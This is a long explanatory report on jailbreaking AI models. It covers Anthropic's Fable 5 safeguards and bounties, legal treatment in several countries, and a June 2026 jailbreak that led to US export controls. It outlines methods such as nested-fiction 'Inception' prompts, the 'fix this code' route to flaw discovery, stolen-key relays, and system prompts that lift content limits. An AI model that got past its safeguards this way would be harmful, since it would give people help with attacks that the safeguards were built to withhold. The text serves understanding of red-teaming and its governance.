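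Because Fable and Mythos share a model, jailbreaking Fable, the public version, is also more valuable than jailbreaking an ordinary chatbot. A person who gets past Fable's extra safeguards may obtain abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for approved customers, which could include expert help in breaking into computers. Anthropic combines the classifiers with safety training, access controls and later checks of users' activity, so one failure does not necessarily expose everything.

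The boundary also depends partly on other companies' products. Anthropic tries to stop Fable from finding software flaws that no other widely available model can find, but allows it to find flaws that many models can, because a refusal achieves little if a competitor's model will answer. The same request may therefore be forbidden one month and acceptable a few months later, once other models have caught up.

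In the document, Anthropic also sides with jailbreakers in an old argument, saying that getting Claude to reveal its system prompt is not a cybersecurity risk and that the company doesn't intend to prevent it.

### Holding a model back

A developer can also withhold a model whose safeguards are not good enough. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", because these fell short of what more capable models required (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). This had delayed some launches. Anthropic had separately limited its staff's use of one model while it improved its monitoring.

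The pause in releases responded to people who misuse models, but much of the coverage concerned a different delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that this six-week postponement applied to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. Its main purposes were to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment.

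The pause is better evidence of the company's priorities than a bounty, because delaying a product costs far more than $35,000. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Still, the sentence about classifiers doesn't identify the models or the standard they have to meet, so an outsider can't tell when the pause should end. Anthropic also had something to gain from looking careful, because its shares had begun trading that month. They rose about 7% after the announcement.

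Amodei presents such steps as part of a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a good practice and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic came to pay bounties for universal jailbreaks, which offers some support for this idea. Pausing a release is much more expensive to copy, because a competitor with weaker classifiers could sell to the customers who are waiting.

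Anthropic has also given a few outsiders far more access than any bounty hunter gets. CyberScoop reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and the consultancy Accenture have evaluators inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators can examine systems that the public never sees, and they presumably know whom to contact about problems they find.

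### Reports that go nowhere

Other people say they can't get an answer. Vaibhav's attempt to warn OpenAI in 2023 was an early case, but a complaint about Anthropic in December 2026 was more serious because it concerned a fault the company had supposedly dealt with. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek account of an article in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that a researcher and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT team, which coordinates reports of software flaws, described seven jailbreaks in July. Between them, the tested models gave recipes for Molotov cocktails, instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on setting up a plant to enrich uranium for weapons. The researcher reported the two jailbreaks that worked on Claude to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

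A few days before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the researcher tried one of the two again, and the same prompts still worked. The researcher says Anthropic did not answer messages about this, and links the silence to the incidents earlier in the year in which Claude agents entered outside companies' systems.

The jailbreak is called Inception, a name that had been used before. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described an "Inception" jailbreak that affected several companies' services. The user asked a model to imagine a fictional situation, then moved to a second one in which the model behaved as though it had no safeguards. If this is the same method, Anthropic had more than a year and a half of public warning.

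The complaint rests on the researcher's account, and Anthropic may have had a reason other than indifference for closing the report. The company concentrates its strongest classifiers on a few catastrophic subjects. A method that still produces a Molotov recipe may fail on the biological questions that concern the company most, and staff may have closed the report for that reason. The uranium advice would be harder to excuse, since the classifiers tested in early 2025 covered nuclear weapons, but the list of dangerous answers covers all the models together and doesn't show which answers came from Claude. Neither indifference nor a focus on catastrophic subjects would justify calling the report resolved if the original prompts still worked, or failing to answer the person who sent it.

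The researcher could at least complain in public, whereas a participant in Anthropic's bounty who found that a "resolved" jailbreak still worked would need the company's permission to reveal it. Replying to outsiders who do speak up takes far less work than building a new classifier, and it is probably the easiest way to persuade them to keep reporting in private. Some researchers have gone further and proposed a safe harbour that would protect good-faith testers from bans and lawsuits.

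### Researcher or abuser

The American sociologist Howard Becker offered a way to think about such disputes in *Outsiders* (1963), which drew on studies of marijuana users and dance musicians. He argued that social groups create deviance by making rules, applying them to particular people and labelling those people as outsiders. On this account, deviance results from how others respond to an act, so explaining who gets the label requires studying the people who make and enforce the rules as well as those who break them.

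AI companies both welcome and prohibit attempts to break their models, and how they label the people who try depends largely on whether they gave permission. Trying to extract nerve agent instructions from Claude was welcome during the week of the open challenge, but using the same prompts a month later broke the rules. Figueroa tested models professionally at Mozilla while breaking OpenAI's rules. Companies can also change their minds about a person, as when Anthropic hired Albert within months of his publishing a collection of jailbreaks.

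Becker also distinguished breaking a rule from being seen to break one, a distinction that covers two groups missed by a simple division into researchers and abusers. Some people are falsely accused, like the network administrator whose harmless question falls within Fable's safety margin. Others break the rules unnoticed, like the fraudster bandcampro, who had every reason to look like an ordinary Gemini customer. If a company tries to catch more of these unnoticed rule-breakers by tightening safeguards that depend on suspicious behaviour, it will tend to falsely accuse more people.

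Becker's approach explains why two people who do the same thing can receive different treatment, but a company can't use it to determine which acts are harmful. Trim and Albert both posted jailbreaks to impress an audience, but Trim went on to offer criminals a hacking tool. Such a tool would harm its victims just as much if everyone called Trim a researcher. A company that judged only by harm would still have to ban some people.

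Companies classify findings as well as the people who make them. After Fable 5's launch, Pliny claimed to have got past its safeguards and published what was supposedly its system prompt. Anthropic replied, according to VPNCentral, that the examples did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems. Willison quotes the company describing the discovery that led the government to act that month as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". These distinctions have technical content, and Anthropic had drawn similar ones in the 2025 challenge, before it was in a public dispute. But it also has an obvious interest in having findings judged less serious.

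For its bounty, Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak, grades the entries and sets the payment. Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest had a better arrangement for disputes, because contestants could appeal to experts from the UK AI Security Institute.

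## What the law forbids and what it protects

AI companies ban people under their own rules. The laws behind those rules are mostly older than chatbots, and legislators wrote them for intruders who guess passwords or exploit faulty code, whereas a typical jailbreaker logs in to their own account and types ordinary sentences. In the United States, that difference seems to keep most jailbreaking out of criminal law, though contract law still applies. The people courts have punished had also done something else, such as making malware or selling obscene material.

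### Logging in with permission

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, is the main American law against hacking. It punishes people who get information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access they have, and it lets some victims sue. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) explains that many courts used to read the ban on exceeding access very broadly. Under that reading, someone with a valid login could break the law by doing anything the computer's owner had forbidden, including in a website's terms of service. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) objected that average users don't read such terms and that they are unlikely to deter a sophisticated attacker.

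The Supreme Court rejected the broad reading in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Van Buren, a police officer, had searched a police database to sell information from it. The Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, but not when they use a permitted part for a bad reason. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts the Court's warning that the government's reading would have made it a crime to embellish a dating profile.

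A ChatGPT customer is allowed to send messages and receive replies. A jailbreak changes what a reply contains, but it doesn't normally let the customer into another part of OpenAI's computers, so under *Van Buren* it probably isn't a crime in itself. Extracting a system prompt is harder to classify because the company may want to keep that text from the user, but no access control separates it from the user's own message.

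*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) concludes that the ruling eased researchers' worries without removing them, partly because the Court did not say that only technical barriers count. A person who returns under a new name after a ban is in a weaker legal position than one who never lost permission. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the company Power Ventures had broken the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Prompt injection can go much further than jailbreaking. An attacker who gets someone's assistant to forward its owner's email has obtained another person's data, which is close to the intrusion Congress had in mind.

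*Van Buren* did not affect contract claims. In 2022, the data company hiQ won a CFAA ruling against LinkedIn over copying public profiles, but later that year a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. An AI company could likewise sue a jailbreaker for breach of contract. It might also claim trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone else's movable property, including a server. To recover much money, though, the company would generally have to show a loss, and a jailbreak that only produces a rude poem costs it no more than an ordinary request. Closing the user's account is quicker and cheaper than bringing either claim.

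### Why phones got an exemption and chatbots did not

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. In 2010 the Librarian exempted people who jailbreak their phones. They needed an exemption because the phone's operating system is a copyrighted program and its maker had locked it. The exemption looks secure because the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller hearing first, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*.

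In the previous round, supporters of AI research asked for an exemption for "trustworthiness research", such as testing whether a model gives biased or harmful answers. An existing exemption protected security research, but bias is not obviously a security flaw. NTIA, the government's telecommunications agency, supported the request. The organisations that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs opposed it, fearing that the exemption could cover disc players. The Librarian turned the request down in October 2024.

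The reasons were better for researchers than the result. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register found that the research did not appear to break section 1201 in the first place, and went through the supposed locks one at a time:

- **Accounts.** A password check does control access, and hacking past one could break the rule. But a banned researcher who opens a new account enters a valid password. Most district courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission.
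- **Rate limits.** These tell users to slow down, and they don't ask for a key. OpenAI's own documentation shows developers how to space out their requests to stay within them.
- **Safety training, system prompts and filters.** An almost infinite variety of prompts can get through these, so they do not work like a lock that opens to one key. The system handles a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt.

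The Register therefore called jailbreaking a chatbot "not analogous" to jailbreaking a phone. The closest technique to traditional circumvention was adding a string of apparently random characters to a prompt, and the Register doubted that even this disabled anything. It was also unclear whether a chatbot's users ever access a copyrighted work. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* adds that to use this rule against somebody, an AI company might have to argue that its model stores copyrighted material, which would help the authors who are suing it.

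Supporters of the petition took some comfort from this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the finding that common methods, including jailbreak prompts and new accounts, do not on their own violate section 1201. The win does seem partial, because AI researchers have only an official opinion, which a court may disregard, rather than a regulation like the one phone owners can rely on. The Register also relied at several points on what she called a thin record, and added that she was not approving of people who open new accounts to evade a ban.

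The petitioners also failed to prove that the rule had stopped anyone's work. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which supported the request, pointed to the many people who had signed a letter calling for legal protection. The signatures are good evidence of anxiety but little evidence that anyone abandoned a project. Abandoned projects are hard to document, since a researcher who gives up has nothing to publish. The Register's more damaging point was that a company can ban a researcher even if copyright law permits the research.

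### A promise not to punish

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms and enforcement methods companies use against abusers also discourage people who test models in good faith. They proposed that the companies themselves solve this problem by promising not to sue these testers or suspend their accounts.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would commit not to sue over good-faith research that follows its published rules for reporting flaws. A researcher who broke those rules, for example by collecting other users' private data, would lose the protection. The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let universities or other independent bodies choose who receives a protected account, so that a company couldn't reserve access for researchers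 it favoured. They also wanted companies to give reasons for suspensions and hear appeals.

The evidence for protecting accounts is stronger than the evidence about lawsuits. Reid Southen, one of the paper's authors, investigated whether the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney banned Southen twice, then banned two replacement accounts and kept the subscription fees. Southen finished the project anyway, and the U.S. Copyright Office held that against the petition. A student with less money might not have finished. The same record describes a team that left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main study partly because repeated failed jailbreaks led to suspension. Longpre and colleagues also observed that independent research had concentrated on Meta's open-weight models, which researchers can test without an account. Bans can therefore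 influence which companies' products outsiders examine, even if no company threatens a researcher with legal action.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers, as the thief who used Claude Code against 17 organisations did. The legal promise handles this reasonably well because a lawsuit usually comes after the event, when a court can look at what the person did with the results. The technical promise is riskier because the company has to decide whether to leave an account open while someone is still using it. Choosing researchers in advance reduces that risk but favours people who are already known, as Anthropic's vetted access to Mythos does.

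Companies also object that a researcher may publish something dangerous. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group, addressed this objection by borrowing more from software security. It proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs and carry legal protection, and a central body to pass each report to every developer it might affect. A central body would be useful for attacks that carry over from one company's model to another's, as many did in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest. It would also need to guard its valuable collection of working attacks well.

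Companies have only partly adopted the 2024 proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard promise that its client companies can adopt, to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised and not to sue over it. Since 2022 the American Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA, but the policy may not cover research on bias, and companies can still sue. The most detailed commitment by several leading developers came from Europe.

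### Rules in Europe, Britain and Texas

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its duties on companies and doesn't make jailbreaking an offence. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't use the word "jailbreak", but an explanatory passage lists the "circumvention of safety measures" among the things these developers should consider.

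A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can meet these duties. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to use independent evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. After release, they also give some independent evaluators free access for further testing. They promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, which covers both protections that Longpre and colleagues had requested.

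The promise applies only if evaluators follow the company's disclosure procedure and do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. The company normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days, but it can do so in exceptional cases, such as when publication would significantly increase a severe risk.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Anthropic's bounty sets no date after which participants may publish, which seems to conflict with the 30-day rule. The company could reply that bounty hunters are not the evaluators the code describes, or that a biological jailbreak falls under the exceptions the code allows. The first reply would show how narrow the protection is. The code does not protect a hobbyist who finds a flaw without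 applying for access.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may be stricter than American law. It forbids knowingly gaining unauthorised access to a program or data, and authorisation depends on whether the person had consent for access "of the kind in question". In 1999 the House of Lords applied those words to an American Express employee who was allowed to open some customers' accounts but had opened others. A prosecutor might argue that a jailbreaker likewise has permission for some answers and not for others. That argument would be strained, because a chatbot composes its answer on the spot, whereas the employee opened existing records. Still, the Act contains no general defence for people who test systems in the public interest. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was considering a defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities.

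In Britain, making an indecent image of a child is a crime, and the law covers computer-generated images that look like photographs. A red teamer who tested whether an image model would produce one would therefore commit the offence if it did, even if the developer had asked for the test. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run these tests under strict conditions. The same bill contained a new offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce such images, which would cover someone who alters an open-weight model for this purpose on a private computer.

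American states have also concentrated on companies. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through "red-team testing", but no protection to an outsider who finds the same problem.

### The case against Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit against the people it calls Storm-2139 is an unusually direct use of American law against people who bypassed an AI system's safeguards, and it depends heavily on their use of stolen access. Microsoft filed the case under seal in December 2024, and a federal court in Virginia unsealed it in January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. In February, Microsoft named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

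Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) alleges that the group collected customers' login details that had been exposed in public sources. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that some defendants then supplied software and relay servers that sent requests to Microsoft's AI service with stolen keys. It alleges that others used these tools to make thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued under the CFAA, the DMCA, trademark law and racketeering law, and added Virginia claims for trespass to chattels and interference with contracts. It asked for damages and a court order to stop the activity.

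Three of the unnamed defendants don't appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. Microsoft sued them for allegedly using the stolen access, and that claim doesn't depend on what they generated. *Van Buren* gives them little help, because they had no authorized access of their own to misuse.

The DMCA claim looks weaker. The Copyright Office had noted four months earlier that most district courts don't consider using a valid password to be circumvention, even when the user has no right to it. Microsoft does allege more than unauthorized use of keys, including software built to get past its technical protections, but the Register of Copyrights had also doubted that safeguards on a model's answers count as access controls.

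Microsoft's lawsuit is civil, so it can't send anyone to prison. Microsoft dropped its claims against one alleged developer in Illinois to avoid complications with any parallel criminal proceedings, but kept the right to sue again. Winning damages from defendants in Iran or Vietnam would be difficult, but the case also let Microsoft use the court's powers to identify people and disrupt their operation, which may have mattered more to it than damages.

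### Convictions in Japan and China

In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court convicted a 25-year-old man from Kawasaki of creating a computer virus with the help of generative AI. The man, who had no professional technical background, asked several chatbots questions without revealing his purpose, then combined their answers into a program resembling ransomware. He hoped to make money from it. The police found no damage from the program. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years.

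Japanese law forbids creating such a program to run on other people's computers without good reason, whether or not anyone uses it. He would have been guilty however he got the code, even if he had copied it from a textbook. If a chatbot answers innocent-looking questions about encryption, the user may not need to jailbreak it.

A jailbreak mattered much more to the courts in China, where selling obscene material is a crime. AlienChat was a companion app that offered young people intimacy and emotional support. Its makers had connected it to a language model from abroad and written a system prompt that overcame the model's limits on sexual content. According to 扬子晚报's newspaper report on the appeal, *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026), the app had about 116,000 registered users by the time of the arrests in April 2024. More than 24,000 of them had paid a total of over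 3.6 million yuan (about half a million dollars). The police examined 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 as obscene, including at least one from 141 of the 150 users.

In September 2025 a Shanghai district court sentenced one defendant to four years in prison and the other to 18 months for producing obscene articles for profit. Both appealed. The appeal court adjourned in January 2026 to consider whether experts should explain the technology, and heard the case again in May. On 3 December it upheld the sentences but changed the offence from "producing" to "producing and disseminating".

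Officials had disagreed about that wording from the start. 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, reports that the police detained one defendant for producing obscene material, but prosecutors eventually charged him with disseminating it. The dispute was about who writes a chatbot's reply. If the user does, by asking for it, the developers look more like people who run a channel. The trial court decided the developers were producers, largely because they had written the system prompt that made a steady supply of obscene replies possible. The appeal court avoided choosing between the two theories by using a combined offence, though "disseminating" is an odd word for a reply sent only to the person who asked for it.

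A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, explained the producer theory more fully in a case that ended by October 2026. Six people, led by a former programmer at a large games company, had jailbroken a model and sold sexual chats and pictures through it. 法治日报's *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports that the service generated more than 370,000 still images but earned only $24,000. The defendants pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants controlled the model's output. All six received fines and prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

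That reasoning is persuasive when applied to people who break a model's limits to sell the result. It would be less fair to a developer whose customers jailbreak an app against the developer's wishes, and the court's emphasis on deliberate tampering suggests that such a developer might escape liability. The trial judge, Zhu Zhanglin, also warned against sentencing by volume alone, because software can produce thousands of pictures with little effort. Courts should ask whether the material spread in public or stayed in a private exchange.

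The Chinese cases would probably have ended differently elsewhere. Written erotica for adults is generally legal in the United States, so an American version of AlienChat might have faced only a legal claim from the company whose model it had jailbroken. OpenAI had planned to sell something similar.

### One jailbreak, three people

Suppose three Americans use the same prompt to get a commercial chatbot to write a program that steals saved passwords. One is testing the chatbot under a contract with its developer. Another is a hobbyist who posts the prompt on a public Discord server. The third sells access to the jailbroken chatbot on a crime forum for $20 a month.

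The tester has the developer's consent, so there is no unauthorised access and no breach of the terms. The contract probably forbids publishing the prompt. It protects the tester only for acts the developer has the authority to permit. Running the program on a stranger's laptop would be a crime, because the developer can't authorise the use of someone else's laptop.

The hobbyist has broken the terms of service and may lose the account. The login was probably lawful under *Van Buren*, and the prompt did not circumvent anything on the Copyright Office's reasoning. American free-speech law protects most publication of technical information, but not help given with the intention that someone else commit a crime. A hobbyist who wrote "look how silly this is" would be much safer than one who answered questions about which bank to try. The same post would be riskier in Britain, where the Computer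 Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply an "article", which includes electronic data, believing it is likely to be used for hacking. A court could decide that a prompt written to produce malware fits that description.

The seller faces the greatest legal risk, though selling a jailbreak is not a named offence. Advertising on a crime forum is strong evidence that the seller meant to help customers break into other people's computers, which could support charges of conspiracy or of aiding the customers' crimes. If the seller used a stolen key to access the chatbot, prosecutors could charge that access under the CFAA without proving anything about the customers.

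## How a jailbreak took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government responded to a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 by acting against the model's developer under export law instead of hacking law. The model had been on public sale for less than four days when the order arrived, and it stayed offline for almost three weeks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day).

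### A launch with a warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model, to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. Only Fable's extra safeguards stopped the public from using what Anthropic described as the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. In early use this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

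The UK AI Security Institute had tested the model and its safeguards before the launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the two versions, includes the institute's findings. Mythos 5 completed an entire attack on one simulated company network in six of ten attempts. The institute judged that the model could attack small, weakly secured networks once it was inside them, although nobody was defending the simulated networks.

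The institute's red teamers took a few hours to find a jailbreak that made Fable 5 answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. They took about two more days to extend it to Fable 5 agents, which sometimes carried out several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get the model to finish a long attack. The institute called these results interim and warned against judging the strength of the safeguards by how long the jailbreaks took. It was still testing when Fable 5 went on sale.

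Anthropic's other tests had gone better. A public bug bounty with Gray Swan drew about 100,000 attempts and roughly 1,000 hours of work, and produced no universal jailbreak. But the contestants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and they could not automate their attacks or go back a step after a refusal. A private contest on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none successful.

Anthropic disclosed the risk on launch day, telling customers that the institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak. It said that probably nobody could prevent such jailbreaks completely, so it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them widely. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and the government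 had not objected.

### Pliny on Wednesday, Amazon on Thursday

Pliny the Liberator's disputed jailbreak of Fable 5 came on 10 June. VPNCentral reported that Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents together to get harmful material on cybersecurity and chemistry out of the model. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that the technique did not get past the safety classifiers. Screenshots can't easily settle the dispute, because Opus 4.8 answers any request the classifiers catch. Some people were convinced anyway. One commenter on Schneier's security blog post *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) compared Pliny to "a wandering Diogenes".

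A different discovery led to the government's order. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way to get information that might help an attacker while testing Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that other laboratories' models were also a concern.

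Axios describes a more urgent warning, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Axios did not name the other companies or explain what they had found. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan say Pliny played any part in the events that led to the order.

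### The order of 12 June

The two sides also describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. Eastern time call that it had 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026).

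The order allowed Americans to keep using Fable 5. But US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality immediately, and the order also covered its own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had shut off both models for everyone, but its other models stayed online.

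That evening Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. It also apologised to customers and called the affair a misunderstanding.

### What the Amazon researchers had found

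Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, to review Amazon's report, and *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the technique based on her review. The researchers gave Fable 5 programs with known flaws. It refused to review them for security problems but agreed to fix them, which required finding the flaws. An attacker could use the same information to decide where to attack.

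Moussouris argued that defenders need this kind of help, and that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at providing it. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to withdraw the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. The signatories accepted that Anthropic's strongest models were good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but denied that the models were "uniquely good" at it.

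Anthropic later tested other models on the same flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also identify them. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and its first statement had mentioned only the discovery of "minor vulnerabilities", not the exploit code. The company later described what the technique unlocked as "routine defensive cybersecurity work", although its rules for Fable 5 list writing exploits among the tasks the classifiers should block. So the safeguards failed at something they were meant to do, but the failure was probably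 harmless.

### The government's case

Officials objected to the company's attitude as well as to the flaw. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, wrote on X that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware quoted Sacks's post as saying that the government then acted "reluctantly". Fortune (2026) reported that White House officials described the controls as a last resort.

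Another source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that it could have avoided the order by pausing access instead of dismissing the flaw as isolated. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports a senior official's harsher description of the company's response.

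Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied that this dispute influenced the order. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier Mythos model, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the *Post*, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

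Some officials also accused Anthropic of ignoring President Trump's recent executive order on AI and cybersecurity by releasing Fable 5 without explicit approval. "They screwed us," one official said, as quoted in The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. The accusation seems unfair. Federal agencies had until August to set up the order's formal process for assessing models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

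The decision is easier to defend as a precaution. Fable's safeguards were meant to keep hundreds of millions of people from using the model to break into weakly protected networks, and Britain's testers had already got partway through them. If the government had waited for someone to demonstrate a serious attack, criminals might already have been able to carry one out. This argument still depends on some sign that Amazon's technique brought users closer to the model's more dangerous abilities. Moussouris and Anthropic both concluded that it did not, and officials published no evidence to the contrary.

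Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is probably true if any jailbreak is enough to remove a model. GPT-5.5, for example, was still on sale in June despite a known jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April after less than six hours of red teaming.

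An official explained the difference to Axios by saying that other models had not passed the level of danger set by Mythos. This position is coherent, but it depends on the model's capability rather than the severity of the jailbreak, so even a trivial flaw in a sufficiently capable model could take that model off the market. Anthropic itself wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a transparent procedure based on technical facts. The main disagreement was therefore about what evidence should be enough to block a model and who should have to produce it.

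### Is using a model an export?

Export law was poorly suited to this purpose. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick's letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter's restrictions applied to foreigners from every country, and it did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

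The letter also assumed that letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. Under the rules, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Fable customers send questions and receive answers, but never see the model's parameters or code. The Commerce Department had classified cloud computing, which works in much the same way, as a service outside these rules.

Commerce could reply that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because a rival can collect enormous numbers of its answers and train a competing model on them. Anthropic has often warned about this practice, called distillation. According to the essay, the reply is weak because the export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. The government would have a stronger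 case about Anthropic employees who handle the model's parameters directly.

*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), an 18 June letter to Lutnick, called the order a significant new use of export controls that raised questions for the rest of the industry. Five days later, a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order. In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, had told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

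### Negotiation and return

Amodei reportedly spent the weekend after the order on the phone to officials. Three senior technical staff from Anthropic were due to meet the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, including Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities (Willison, 2026). Willison was not optimistic that Fable 5 would return quickly. Officials were reportedly demanding guardrails that nobody could bypass, which most specialists consider impossible. A source quoted in his post thought the dispute might simply need "an attitude fix", so that people in the administration no longer felt dismissed.

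The talks ended on Tuesday with the controls still in place. By Thursday, Politico was reporting work on a deal that would include a shared method for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

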